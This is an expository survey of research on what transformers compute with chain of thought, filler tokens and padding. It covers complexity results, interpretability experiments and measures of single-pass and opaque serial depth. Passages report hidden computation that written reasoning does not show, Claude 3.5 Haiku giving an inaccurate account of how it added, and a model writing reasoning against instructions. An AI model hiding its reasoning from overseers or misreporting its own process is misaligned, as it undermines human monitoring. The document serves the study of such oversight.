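Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how the problems a transformer can solve depend on the number of steps it writes. Together with the results by Li, Liu and colleagues, this gives the following picture for inputs of n tokens:

| Number of written steps | Problems the model can solve |
|---|---|
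| None | Only problems in TC0 |
| Proportional to log n | Still only problems in TC0, under suitable assumptions about rounding |
| Proportional to n | Everything a finite automaton can solve, including the S5 problem, and some harder problems |
| Polynomial in n | Exactly the problems in P |

A short chain adds little because a circuit can check all possible chains at once. Suppose the input has 1,024 tokens and the model writes ten tokens, each 0 or 1. For each of the 1,024 possible chains, the circuit runs ten copies of the single-pass circuit in parallel to check that the model would have written each token after the ones before it. Exactly one chain passes, and the circuit outputs the answer that follows it. The depth stays constant, and the number of chains is polynomial in the length of the input. For a chain of n such tokens, the circuit would have to check 2^n possibilities, too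 many for a circuit of polynomial size. Merrill and Sabharwal prove a looser limit, that logarithmic memory is enough to simulate a model with a short chain, and report that they know of no concrete problem where logarithmically many steps would help.

A transformer can follow any finite automaton, as in the table of swaps, if it writes one step per input token plus one for the answer. To find the right move at each step, it has to compare counts made at different tokens. An attention head that weights all positions equally produces a count x divided by the number of positions i, so the same count gives different values at different tokens. Merrill and Sabharwal remove the divisor with layer normalization. The model forms the vector (x/i, 1/i, −x/i, −1/i) and scales it to length 1. For a count of 3, the result is (0.67, 0.22, −0.67, −0.22) whatever i is. The dot product of two such vectors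 is 1 if the counts are equal and smaller otherwise, so attention can match a written token with the correct move.

The differences are tiny, however. The dot product is 0.997 for counts of 3 and 4, and for 1,000 and 1,001 it differs from 1 by only about 5 × 10^−13, so it rounds to 1 in 32-bit precision. The proof avoids this problem by letting precision grow with the length of the run and using attention that always selects the highest score. It also assumes a slightly more flexible form of layer normalization than usual. The proof shows that suitable weights exist in an idealized transformer, but real models may find their place differently.

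For longer chains, the model simulates a Turing machine, which has a control state and reads and writes symbols on a tape. Each token records one change, consisting of the new state, the symbol written and the direction of movement. To find the symbol at the machine's current position, the model adds up the movements so far and then attends to the latest token that recorded a change at that position. The model can therefore solve any problem in P with polynomially many steps. It cannot solve problems outside P with that many steps, because an ordinary computer can simulate the whole run in polynomial time.

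Li, Liu and colleagues use a different construction, in which each token is the output of one gate in a Boolean circuit. The position vectors contain the wiring, so on each pass the model can fetch the gate's two inputs and apply the gate. The model can simulate any circuit with T gates in T steps, even at fixed precision. But the wiring depends on the input length, so this construction needs a different transformer for each length.

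Both results leave open whether a somewhat longer chain always lets a transformer solve more problems. *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran, 2026) proves that it does once the chain is at least as long as the input. For example, for inputs of length n, some problems can be solved in about n^1.01 steps but not in a number of steps proportional to n. Unlike the limit on the S5 problem, this result doesn't depend on an unproved conjecture. It relies on a 1965 theorem that computers can solve more problems when they have sufficiently more time.

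Translating that theorem directly gives only a coarse result, that transformers can solve more problems with t^9 steps than with t. The gap is this large because a Turing machine needs far more time to simulate attention than the transformer needs to compute it. Le and colleagues refine the result by adding blank symbols to the input, which makes the same chain short relative to the input. If a small increase in the exponent did not let transformers solve more problems, it would follow by padding that the next increase did not either. Repeating the argument would eventually contradict the coarse result.

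### How many steps a problem needs

Writing one order per swap is sufficient, and Amiri, Huang and colleagues (2025) show in *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* that the chain cannot be much shorter when each attention head reads from only one position. For every problem that a finite automaton can solve, either the problem is in AC0 and the transformer needs no written steps, or the number of steps must grow at least in proportion to the input length. Parity and the S5 problem are both in the second group, and the proof does not rely on any unproven conjecture.

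The proof extends Hahn's argument about hard attention. It first fixes a small share of the input bits so that each value in the network depends on only a limited number of the remaining bits. Each written token then depends on a limited number of bits, say 20. If the chain has n/100 tokens, fixing another n/5 bits determines every token in it, including the answer. Many input bits are still free, but none of them can change the answer, so the model can't be computing parity, which changes whenever any single bit is flipped.

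Amiri and colleagues prove similar limits for other problems and construct chains that nearly match them. The table leaves out constant factors:

| Problem | Steps needed | Steps that are enough |
|---|---|---|
| Parity of N bits | N | N |
| Product of two N-digit binary numbers | N | N log N |
| Median of N numbers | N | N |
| Path in an acyclic graph with E one-way edges and V vertices | E log V | E log V |

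For multiplication, the school method takes about N² steps. The shorter chain uses the Fourier transform, a standard technique for fast multiplication.

These limits do not apply to softmax attention, which can average over many positions. Chiang and Cholak's two-layer transformer computes parity with no written steps. Training usually fails to find such solutions, and Amiri and colleagues leave open whether another kind of attention allows chains that are both much shorter and learnable. In their experiments on strings of up to 500 bits, transformers learned parity if they wrote the running result after at least about every third bit, but failed with larger gaps. DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o1-mini also wrote chains that grew at least in proportion to input length on parity and multiplication, although they might have been able to use shorter ones.

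Simulating a Turing machine can make the chain much longer than the problem requires, because the machine has to move along its tape to reach a distant symbol. An ordinary computer can read any memory cell in one step, and in *Efficiently Representing Algorithms with Chain-of-Thought Transformers*, Li, Svete and colleagues (2026) simulate an idealized version of one directly. Whenever the program stores a value, the model writes the address and the value. To read a cell, the model uses attention to find the most recent entry with that address and copy its value. If a sorting program swaps the 12 in cell 3 with the 5 in cell 7, the model only has to write that cell 3 now contains 5 and cell 7 contains 12.

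Because the model writes addresses and values bit by bit, each instruction takes a number of tokens proportional to the length of a memory word, or to its square if the program multiplies or divides. Sorting 1,000 items takes roughly 10,000 instructions with 14-bit words. Leaving out constant factors, that is 140,000 tokens, compared with 100 million if the chain simulates a Turing machine. The proofs cover models whose width grows slowly with the length of the run, models that pass vectors instead of tokens from one step to the next, and hybrids with a recurrent layer, but not an ordinary transformer of fixed width that writes ordinary tokens. Textbook running times are therefore at best a rough guide to how long a language model's chain must be.

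### What the network does at each step

Cabannes, Arnal and colleagues (2024), in *Iteration Head*, found that small transformers learn a particular way of looking up the next input item. The models had two layers with one attention head each, and were trained on sequences of up to 32 items. The tasks were copying, computing parity, and repeatedly multiplying a number by the next item and adding 1, modulo 11. For every task, the models wrote the current state after each item.

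The first layer's head attends to the marker at the end of the input and retrieves its position. The feedforward block then calculates which move comes next. In the example with eight swaps, when the model is at position 12 and the marker is at position 9, the next move is number 12 − 9 + 1 = 4. The second layer's head attends to that move. The previous state is the token the model has just read, so it is already in the residual stream and doesn't have to be retrieved. The last feedforward block combines the move and the state.

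Cabannes and colleagues call this arrangement an iteration head. The trained models' attention patterns matched it and did not depend on the items in the sequence. To test whether the lookup is separate from the update, the researchers took a model trained to copy and retrained only its last feedforward block on parity. It reached 100% accuracy, so the attention layers could serve both tasks unchanged. This is stronger evidence of the separation than the attention patterns alone.

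Zhang, Du and colleagues tested harder updates in *Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought* (2025). They trained models similar to GPT-2 on three groups with 60 elements each, A5 and two solvable groups. The models read a sequence of moves and wrote the state after each one. A sequence counted as correct only if every state was right. Accuracy was nearly perfect on all three groups, even when sequences had 100 times as many moves as the model had layers. Looped transformers and ordinary ones without written states failed on long sequences.

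The researchers also trained models on sequences whose moves all came from one part of the group and tested them on sequences that mixed all the moves. The transformers that wrote out intermediate states still succeeded, so they probably did not rely on a pattern in the input sequence alone.

Activation patching on A5 located most of the computation in feedforward blocks. The first block had its effect at the position of the current move, and the last few had theirs at the position of the most recent written state. Some attention heads carried information from the first position to the second, as an iteration head does, but replacing any single head had little effect. The final feedforward block accounted for 72% of the increase in the correct state's score.

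A5 has 60 × 60 = 3,600 combinations of a move and a previous state, and 60 of them lead to each new state. In the final block, Zhang and colleagues could match 90% of the neurons to a single new state each, because each neuron was active mainly on the combinations that lead to that state. The figures for the two blocks before it were 80% and 39%. Two combinations that led to the same state activated almost the same neurons, while two that led to different states shared almost none. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the model contains a finite automaton.

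The neurons alone are weaker evidence for this than the figures suggest, because any model that predicts the next state correctly is likely to have neurons near its output that promote the right token. Patching and the test with mixed moves are stronger evidence, because patching shows which information the model uses and the test shows that its rule applies to new sequences.

### Proofs by reasoning models

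Current reasoning models write long chains of thought before they answer. Amiri and colleagues noted in early 2025 that these could already total millions of tokens for a single task. Even without counting a chain of thought, writing out OpenAI's claimed proof about matrix multiplication took many forward passes, one per token. Ten pages is roughly 10,000 tokens, so a model with 80 layers would apply 800,000 layers in sequence to write them.

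The same model might still fail to track a long series of swaps when it has to answer immediately, so the proof is not evidence against the TC0 limit. The proof also does not show that the model needed all those steps, because complexity classes do not measure how hard it is to find one particular proof.

### Steps that the model does not use

A model can write correct steps and still get its answer in another way. After giving the answer to an addition problem, Claude 3.5 Haiku described carrying the 1, which did not match how it had added. The steps a model writes before its answer could be equally misleading.

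Zhang and colleagues tested this by inserting wrong states into the chain. When the error was in an earlier state, the model still predicted the next state almost perfectly. When it was in the most recent state, accuracy fell to 1.7%, about what guessing among 60 states would give. The model therefore relied only on the most recent state, as the automaton account predicts.

When the researchers included such errors in the training data, accuracy after a wrong final state rose to 89.6%. Probes could read the correct previous state at the last position until the final feedforward block, even though the written token was wrong. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the model recovered the correct state from its own activations at the previous step. In another experiment, they left out some of the written states during training. Probes could then read the next three states, with later states appearing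 in later layers. A model can therefore compute states before writing them, or correct for errors in its written steps, without any visible sign.

A model's depth limits how many sequential steps it can carry out in its activations during a single pass. If a task needs more steps than that, some of the work has to pass through written tokens. Even then, the model may use those tokens in a way that doesn't match what they mean to a reader.

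### Why long chains are hard to learn

An automaton with the right transitions works on sequences of any length, but the models Zhang and colleagues trained did not. These models had learned from sequences of up to 20 moves, and their accuracy fell steeply just beyond that:

| Moves | 20 | 21 | 22 | 23 | 24 | 25 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequences with every state correct | 99% | 98% | 87% | 53% | 24% | 9% | 0% |

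An LSTM made no mistakes at any of these lengths. Accumulated random errors cannot explain the drop, because 99% accuracy at 20 moves implies an error rate of about 1 in 2,000 per step, and at that rate the model would still get nearly 99% of 25-move sequences right. More likely, the model no longer finds the right move once the sequence extends past the positions it has learned. Zhang and colleagues call the learned algorithm robust, but that description fits the tests with errors and skipped states better than it fits this test.

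Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026), in *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)*, give a theoretical reason to expect such failures. They model length generalization with counting programs and prove that if such a program can write the whole chain using a finite vocabulary and standard positional information, the problem is in TC0. If TC0 ≠ NC1, a transformer can express a chain for the S5 problem that works at every length, but should not be able to learn one reliably from short examples. This conclusion assumes an idealized learning procedure that differs from ordinary training, so for real models it is a prediction rather than a proven limit.

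Kraus and colleagues identify two operations that cause trouble on longer inputs, and propose a change of format for each. One is finding or copying an item by its position, which an iteration head has to do on every pass. The other is finding the latest of several values recorded for the same thing.

They address the first by putting a unique label, called a signpost, next to every input item, so the model can match labels instead of calculating positions. They address the second by recording each change in the chain with both the old and the new value. Suppose x starts at 0 and then changes from 0 to 1, 1 to 0, and 0 to 1. The model can count two changes to 1 and one away from it, and so work out that x is now 1 without knowing which entry came last. With both formats and an unlimited supply of labels, transformers can in theory learn to simulate any Turing machine at every length. A real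 model needs only enough labels to cover its context window.

Although parity is in TC0, the intermediate steps still need a suitable format. The usual chain records the parity after each bit, so the model has to find the next bit by position. Kraus and colleagues instead let the model alternate between "even" and "odd", starting with "even", until it has written one more word than there are 1s in the input. The last word is the answer. For 1101, which has three 1s, the model writes "even, odd, even, odd", so the answer is odd.

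The researchers trained transformers with 25 million parameters on inputs of up to 30 items and tested them on up to 60. On parity, the new format worked at twice the training length, while the usual one failed. On S5, signposts alone worked up to about 1.7 times the training length, and adding the value changes improved the results. They report the best three training runs for each format, chosen partly by performance on longer inputs, so these results show what training can achieve, not how a typical run performs.

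The formats also helped pretrained models without special training. Three open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters generally did better on S5 sequences of 10 to 30 permutations, especially the longer ones, when the worked examples in the prompt included signposts. In another test, the same models read programs that repeatedly overwrote variables and had to give the final values without writing out any steps. They did much better when a comment after each assignment stated the old and new values. This improvement came entirely from the comments in the prompt, which made the latest value easier to find.

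## Filler tokens that carry no information

A model that writes out its steps gets more positions at which to compute, and it can read its own results back as input. Filler tokens, such as a row of dots between the question and the answer, provide only the extra positions. They are the same for every question, so they carry no information about it.

### Why a row of dots can help

Each dot has its own vector in the residual stream, and every layer updates that vector. With 100 dots, an 80-layer model makes 8,000 extra updates before it answers, but the longest chain of dependent updates is still only 80 updates long. The dots cannot lengthen this chain the way written reasoning can, even if the model generates them itself, because a fixed row of dots carries no result from one pass to the next.

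The dots can, for example, carry out the parallel tests that a threshold circuit uses for parity. Suppose five dots follow the string 10110. The first dot tests whether the string has at least one 1, the second whether it has at least two, and so on. Each test needs only an average over the string, so one layer can run all five. The results are 1, 1, 1, 0 and 0. The answer position then adds the results at the odd-numbered dots and subtracts those at the even-numbered ones. The difference is 2 − 1 = 1, so the number of 1s is odd. If it were even, the difference would be 0. Without the dots, only the last position in a language model can read the whole string, and its vector would have to hold all five results.

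### How far padding can go

Adding polynomially many blank tokens, known as padding, does not let a transformer with a fixed number of layers compute anything outside TC0, because the circuit that simulates it only has to process a longer input. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) resolved an open question in *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* by proving the converse, that such transformers can compute everything in TC0 with enough padding.

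Their proof uses logical sentences with phrases such as "for every position", like the sentences that describe log-precision transformers. The logic also has a phrase for "most pairs of positions", and its sentences can express every problem in TC0. A sentence that refers to k positions in a string of length n involves n^k combinations of positions, and the proof gives each combination its own blank token.

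Take the sentence "Every a has a b somewhere after it" and a string of ten symbols. The sentence refers to two positions, i for the a and j for the b, so the model needs 100 blanks. The blank for i = 3 and j = 7 does the following:

1. It looks up the seventh symbol and checks whether it is a b. It also checks that 7 is greater than 3.
2. It attends equally to the ten blanks with i = 3 and finds the proportion that passed both checks. If this is above 1/20, at least one b comes after position 3.
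3. It looks up the third symbol. If that is an a with no b after it, the blank records a failure.
4. It averages over all values of i in the same way. The sentence is true if more than 19/20 of them recorded no failure.

The number of layers depends on how deeply the phrases in the sentence are nested, not on the length of the string. Because a language model attends only to earlier tokens, the full construction uses a separate block of blanks for each layer, and each block attends to the one before it. The construction also assumes average hard attention and a slightly modified layer normalization. The padding quickly becomes impractical, since a sentence that refers to three positions needs a billion blanks for a string of 1,000 tokens.

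Padded transformers stay in TC0, so padding does not remove the limit on the S5 problem. Merrill and Sabharwal therefore also consider padded transformers that repeat a block of layers. They use the class TC^d, which is defined like TC0 except that circuit depth may grow in proportion to (log n)^d. When d is at least 1, padded transformers that repeat a block about (log n)^d times can solve exactly the problems in TC^d. With 1,024 tokens, that is about 10 repetitions for d = 1 and 100 for d = 2.

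| Transformer | Problems it can solve |
|---|---|
| Fixed number of layers, no padding | Only problems in TC0, perhaps not all |
| Fixed number of layers, polynomial padding | Exactly those in TC0 |
| Polynomial padding, block repeated about (log n)^d times | Exactly those in TC^d, including the S5 problem and graph connectivity |
| Fixed number of layers, polynomially many written steps | Exactly those in P |

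In the proof, when the input describes a circuit, a padded, looped transformer evaluates it level by level, with padding supplying the circuit's width and looping its depth. For other inputs, the model first has to work out the description, which a computer can do with logarithmic memory. A padded, looped transformer can do this too, because it can solve graph connectivity, which is complete for problems of this kind.

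### Where filler provably adds power

These results do not show that a transformer needs padding to compute everything in TC0. London and Kanade (2025), in *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers*, proved that filler lets transformers compute more functions when each number has a fixed number of bits and the width of the vectors grows with the logarithm of the input length. These transformers compute only some of the functions in AC0 without filler, but exactly the functions in AC0 with polynomially many pause tokens, the paper's term for filler.

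The construction assigns a pause token to every gate and every wire of an AC0 circuit, and the position vectors encode the wiring. Two transformer layers compute each level of the circuit. The first copies the outputs of earlier gates to the wires, and the second combines the wires' values at the next gate.

London and Kanade show that transformers without pause tokens cannot compute some functions. Their proof reverses the simulation, using a circuit to simulate the transformer. For n tokens, about n^k gates are enough, where k is fixed. Some functions in AC0 need more gates than that, so the transformer cannot compute them. Complexity theorists have already proved that such functions exist, so the argument does not rely on a conjecture.

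This version of the result allows completely different weights for each input length. If one procedure has to generate the weights for every length, London and Kanade prove a gain only for each fixed number of layers, and only with more than polynomially many pause tokens. With log precision, pause tokens again allow a transformer to compute everything in TC0, but they could not prove that it computes less without them. That would require showing that some functions in TC0 need very large circuits, which nobody knows how to do. Pause tokens might therefore add no expressiveness under log precision, which most of the limits on transformers assume.

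### Training models to use filler

London and Kanade also trained a two-layer transformer to compute the parity of strings of 20 to 300 bits. When they trained it on the answer alone, it never did better than guessing, with or without pause tokens. They then added training labels for intermediate results. With pause tokens, each token's label was the result of one of the threshold tests described above. Without pause tokens, each label was the parity of the string so far, because only the last position could attend to the whole string.

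The model without pause tokens did no better than chance once inputs reached 100 bits, while the model with them did much better. The two models were also trained on different labels, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the extra positions. A fairer comparison is with a model that had no pause tokens but could attend in both directions, which let it learn from the same threshold labels as the pause-token model. It was nearly perfect up to 200 bits, but the model with pause tokens still did better. These results are averages over three training runs.

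Earlier studies also suggested that models had to learn to use filler. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Verdun and Marks, 2026) reports that a 2023 study by Lanham and colleagues found no benefit when dots replaced the written reasoning of commercial language models. In 2024, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman showed that small transformers could learn to use filler, but only if their training examples included intermediate steps that the models could compute in parallel. Goyal and colleagues, also in 2024, found gains on several benchmarks when pretraining included pause tokens, but mixed results when only fine-tuning did.

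### Gains without special training

More recent models can benefit from filler without any such training. Ryan Greenblatt reported this in 2025 for mathematical problems and found that repeating the question also helped. A repeated question isn't strictly filler, because it contains information about the problem, even though none of it is new. One plausible reason it helps is that each word in the second copy can attend to the entire first copy, while words in the first copy can attend only to what precedes them. Greenblatt also found that 300 counting tokens raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on three-hop questions from 18% to 34%.

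Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, compared 13 models on 1,000 multiplications of four-digit numbers and 1,000 expressions with five to seven nested operations. The models had to answer immediately, after ten solved examples. In the filler condition, the numbers from 1 to 100 came before each answer. The table gives the percentage of correct answers without and with filler for seven of the models:

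| Model | Nested arithmetic | Multiplication |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8 → 57.0 | 71.8 → 81.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 31.5 → 40.2 | 61.0 → 65.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0 → 61.7 | 96.0 → 97.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5 → 32.7 | 70.6 → 77.9 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 13.6 → 14.1 | 77.0 → 82.7 |
| GLM-5 | 11.9 → 13.4 | 42.2 → 39.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.0 → 9.7 | 69.6 → 69.2 |

The largest reported gain, from 61.7% to 91.7% for Claude Opus 4.6 on arithmetic, is not reliable. In the filler condition, the model wrote out its reasoning in about 90% of its outputs, despite instructions not to. The researchers discarded those outputs, which probably left problems that were easier than average. The 11-point gain for Claude Opus 4.5 is better evidence, because the researchers could prevent written reasoning by starting that model's response with "Answer:".

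Qwen3-235B did benefit from other kinds of filler. All 17 types that Baherwani and colleagues tried raised its accuracy on a third task, counting the variables in a short program. The effect on multiplication depended on the type, and no type helped on nested arithmetic. The researchers suggest that filler helps only if a model already has some ability at the task. That could explain why Qwen3-235B gained nothing on arithmetic, but not why DeepSeek V3.2 gained nothing despite starting from a higher accuracy than Claude Sonnet 4.5.

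Attempts to train Qwen3-235B to benefit from filler tokens also failed. After reinforcement learning on multiplication, the model got 73.2% of 10,000 problems right without filler and 73.6% with it, a difference that could be due to chance. Fine-tuning on filler sequences that Claude Opus 4.5 generated raised accuracy equally with and without filler.

### Effects other than extra computation

Filler can also change a model's behaviour. When lists of animals or fruits came before the answer, another model, Qwen3.5-397B, fell from 90.6% accuracy on multiplication to almost zero because it produced very long outputs instead of short answers. The drop doesn't measure its ability to multiply, and a smaller change in behaviour could just as easily raise a score.

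Without solved examples in the prompt, adding counting tokens as filler raised Qwen3-235B's accuracy on multiplication from 57.3% to 60.9%. Baherwani and colleagues then prevented the filler positions from attending to anything before them, including the question, and accuracy was still 60.7%. The filler positions could not have computed anything about the two numbers, so the gain must have another cause, such as a change in how the answer position distributes its attention.

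In other models, the effect of filler placement gives some evidence of extra computation. For Claude Opus 4.5, repeating the word "pause" after the question raised multiplication accuracy by 8.9 points, compared with 1.6 points when the filler came before the question. On nested arithmetic, accuracy rose by 6.7 points with filler after the question and fell by 1.6 points with filler before it. This pattern is expected if the model uses filler positions for useful computation, because it can process the question only at positions that come after it.

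Patching experiments on Qwen3-235B show roughly which layers use the filler. When the model had to count variables, animal names worked well as filler and Fibonacci numbers worked poorly. The researchers copied the activations at all filler positions from a run with animal names into a run with Fibonacci numbers. At layers 0 to 30, this recovered more than 90% of the difference in accuracy, but by layer 60 it recovered only 40%, and from layer 70 it recovered nothing. High recovery at the earliest layers is expected because replacing the activations there is almost the same as replacing the words. The decline after layer 30 suggests that information moves from the filler to the answer position mostly between layers 30 and 70 of the model's 94.

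### Reading intermediate values at the dots

Brauer and colleagues looked for the intermediate values themselves in two large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. They used four tasks:

| Task | Example | DeepSeek V3 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fact plus a number | The age at which Mozart died, plus 93 | 54% → 72% | not reported |
| Sum of two facts | The atomic number of tungsten plus that of carbon | 21% → 24% | 27% → 36% |
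| Letter of a name | The last letter of the capital of Haryana | 61% → 70% | 69% → 75% |
| Equations | If bec = 50 and cad = 2 × bec − 21, what is 2 × cad − 29? | 31% → 61% | 18% → 36% |

Kimi K2 received a slightly easier version of the equations. Dots, counting and the alphabet helped about equally on the first task, while scrambled sequences helped less. Kimi K2.5, a later model trained to reason in writing, also did better with filler when it had to answer without written reasoning. On the equations, its accuracy rose from 29% to 39% when it generated 25 dots itself.

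The researchers read the activations with the logit lens. A model's last step scores every possible next token, and the logit lens applies that step to a vector from an earlier layer or another position to show which tokens score highest there. Unlike a probe, it needs no training.

In the example that asks for the sum of two facts, the values are 74 and 6 and the answer is 80. When DeepSeek V3 answered such questions correctly after ten dots, the first value was easiest to read near the start of the filler and the second at a later dot. The sum appeared in the last layers, just before the answer. At the best layer and position for each, the top-scoring number was the first value in 79% of cases, the second in 58% and the sum in 88%. The best position for the first value was the label "Filler:" before the dots, so not all of the information is held at the dots. When the model answered incorrectly,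 both values were usually still readable but the sum was not, which suggests that it had recalled the facts but failed to add them.

These measurements require knowing which values to look for. Brauer and colleagues therefore also built a procedure that works from the activations alone:

1. It applies the logit lens at every filler position in the second half of the layers.
2. It subtracts each token's average probability across all examples, which removes tokens that score highly whatever the question is.
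3. It adds up what remains for each token and keeps the 50 highest-scoring tokens.
4. It gives this list to another language model, which guesses the intermediate values without seeing the question.

On questions the models answered correctly, the best judge's top two guesses included the values in 82% to 94% of cases, depending on the task and model. Without a judge, the two highest-scoring tokens of the relevant kind matched the target in 35% to 85% of cases.

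The judge's figures overstate how clearly the numbers appear in the activations. For the sum of two facts on DeepSeek V3, the judge found both values in 82% of cases, but in only 36% when the researchers removed all words from the list. When they kept the words and replaced the two correct numbers with random ones, the judge still named both correct numbers in 39% of cases, presumably by working them out from element names on the list, which the model could have copied from the question. The equations give cleaner evidence because their variable names are meaningless. The intermediate value (79 in the example) was among the top two numbers in 82% of cases without a judge, and a judge added almost nothing.

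### Testing whether the model uses those values

The model may not use the values that can be read from its activations, so Brauer and colleagues also ran a form of activation patching. They copied the keys and values that attention reads at the filler positions from one run of DeepSeek V3 into another, without changing the second run's question. For example, the second question might be Mozart's age at death plus 93 (128), while the copied keys and values came from a question about the atomic number of silicon plus 93 (107). If the model uses the fact stored at the filler positions, its answer should move from 128 towards 107.

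In 500 such pairs with 100 dots, the other question's answer rose from about 96th to 11th place in the model's ranking of next tokens, and became the model's answer in 13% of cases. For the equations, it rose from 236th to 15th place and became the answer in 6%. Complete switches may be rare because the answer position can still attend directly to the original question.

A further test located the two values in sums of two facts, using pairs of questions that shared one element and differed in the other. When the first element differed, copying all 53 filler positions (50 dots and the tokens around them) moved the other question's answer up 70 places. Copying only the 12 positions where the first value was often readable with the logit lens moved it up 65, and copying the other 41 moved it up only 12. This is strong evidence that DeepSeek V3 stores specific intermediate values at particular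 filler positions and uses them.

It does not conflict with the blocked-attention test on Qwen3-235B, which used a different model and task. Filler can help in more than one way, and a gain in accuracy alone is not enough to tell which.

### Do gains on serial problems fit the theory?

Each step in the equations seems to depend on the one before. To get from bec = 50 to the answer, the model computes 100, then 79, then 158, then 129. Filler nearly doubled DeepSeek V3's accuracy, even though it adds no sequential steps.

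This is compatible with the theory. Four steps are few for a model with about 60 layers, and DeepSeek V3 solved 31% of the problems without filler, so its depth was sufficient in at least those cases. Extra positions could still help it find the right variables among the distractors in the prompt, or keep intermediate values separate. The problem can also be solved partly in parallel, because the two rules combine into 4 × bec − 71, which one position could work out while another looks up bec.

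The logit lens usually shows the intermediate value 79, which suggests that DeepSeek V3 does not take this shortcut. It also suggests that the filler does not lengthen the chain. Without filler, the steps appear at the answer position, with earlier steps in earlier layers. With 25 dots, the steps appear in the same layer order but are spread over the dots. When the model writes its reasoning, each value instead appears just before the model writes it. Brauer and colleagues say they made this comparison visually and on a single task, so it is only suggestive.

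The gains also level off as the filler gets longer, and eventually shrink. The theory suggests a plateau, because more dots never add depth, but very long filler might also disrupt the model. A stronger test would increase the number of dependent steps, for example with longer sequences of S5 permutations. If filler adds only width, more dots should stop helping once the sequences are long enough, while written steps should still help.

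## How much current models compute in one pass

The experiments so far tested narrow skills, such as composing permutations or following paths in graphs. A broader measure of what a model can do without written steps is how long people take to answer the questions it can answer immediately. By this measure, leading models have improved quickly since 2019, although they have barely become deeper. *Computational depth is all you need* (Vegesna and Dahal, 2026) puts frontier models at around 100 layers, about as many as GPT-3 had six years earlier.

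### Minutes of human work without written steps

In *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, Ward, Gould and Woodruff report tests of 14 models, from GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-5.5 (2026), on 43 benchmarks covering mathematics, coding, general knowledge, tool use and other areas. Prompts and restrictions on the output format kept the models from writing any reasoning before answering.

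The researchers rated each question by the time people need to solve it with a calculator, pencil and paper. They had measured times for some benchmarks, ran small trials for others, and used estimates by Claude Opus 4.7 for the rest. They then fitted a curve to each model's results, which has the form

chance of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the human time and b controls how quickly accuracy falls as questions get longer. When t equals h, the chance is 50%, and the researchers call h the model's time horizon. It is not a sharp cutoff. With b = 1 and a horizon of three minutes, a model would get 75% of one-minute questions right and 25% of nine-minute questions.

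GPT-5.5 had a horizon of about three minutes. Across all models, the horizon doubled every 373 days (95% confidence interval 167 to 691 days). If the trend continues, the horizon will reach about 7 minutes by 2028 and 25 minutes by 2030. An earlier study by Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of 182 days for software tasks on which models can write out their reasoning. The two trends separate after GPT-4, and Ward and colleagues attribute this to written reasoning, which produced most of the later gains.

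As a second measure of a question's difficulty, the researchers counted the reasoning tokens in the shortest of OpenAI's o3-mini's successful attempts, out of eight tries. On this scale, GPT-5.5 has a horizon of about 1,500 tokens, and the horizon's doubling time is 437 days.

The trend is more certain than the level. The trend stayed roughly the same when the researchers used only questions with measured human times or left out any single model. The level depends on which questions the benchmarks contain, and some test recall of facts more than reasoning. Forcing a reasoning model to answer immediately may also make it perform below its ability. Conversely, success on tasks that require long answers or several rounds of tool use does not show what one pass can do, because the model makes many passes and can read its own output.

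Neither horizon measures how many steps a model performs in sequence. A person adds up a column of numbers one at a time, whereas a network can add many pairs at once. Similarly, some words in a chain of 1,500 tokens carry no result, and a network could do some of the steps in parallel. A three-minute horizon is therefore consistent with models failing at very short serial tasks, such as combining two permutations.

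### Measuring depth as the longest path

The number of layers is a crude measure of depth because architectures differ in what a layer contains. In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) propose counting gates instead. Their circuits work on numbers rather than bits. Each gate either combines two numbers, for example by adding or multiplying them, or applies a function such as a square root to one number.

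Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest path through a model's computation that does not pass through a point a person can interpret. The researcher marks these points, which are usually the tokens the model reads and writes. Many circuits can compute the same function, so the definition uses the shallowest one whose size is polynomial in the number of the model's parameters. The size limit prevents a shallow but enormous lookup table from replacing the network. Finding the shallowest circuit is probably infeasible, but any circuit that computes the function gives an upper bound.

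Two-input gates can add n numbers only in pairs, which takes about log2 n levels, while a threshold circuit needs only a constant number of levels. A transformer's opaque serial depth therefore grows slightly with input length, even though the transformer stays inside TC0.

Gemma 3 1B, a small open model from Google, has 26 layers and represents each token by 1,152 numbers. To multiply such a vector by a matrix, the circuit forms all the products at once and adds them in 11 rounds, for a depth of 12. In 22 of the layers, each token attends only to a window of 512 tokens. The table shows the depth of one such layer, first as Brown-Cohen and colleagues count it and then as Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, do:

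| Part of the layer | Brown-Cohen and colleagues | Sheffield and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Normalization before attention | 17 | 0 (in parallel) |
| Attention | 71 | 42 |
| Normalization after attention, addition to the running sum | 18 | 3 |
| Normalization before the feedforward block | 17 | 0 (in parallel) |
| Feedforward block | 28 | 25 |
| Normalization after it, addition to the running sum | 18 | 3 |
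| Total | 169 | 73 |

In the other four layers, attention covers the whole context of up to 32,768 tokens. Brown-Cohen and colleagues count two sums over the tokens in each layer, and each sum takes six more rounds than before, so the depth of the layer is 181. With 19 levels for the input and 29 for the output, the total is

22 × 169 + 4 × 181 + 19 + 29 = 4,490.

Sheffield and colleagues calculate a depth of 22 × 73 + 4 × 79 + 32 = 1,954 for the same model. Their gates can compute any function of two 32-bit values, so one gate can replace several. Gemma's numbers have 16 bits, so two fit in one value, and the circuit calculates most normalization factors while it multiplies by the next matrix. A program that Brown-Cohen and colleagues wrote to automate their method gives 5,728. All three figures are valid upper bounds, so a depth means little by itself, and comparing models is useful only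 when their depths are counted in the same way.

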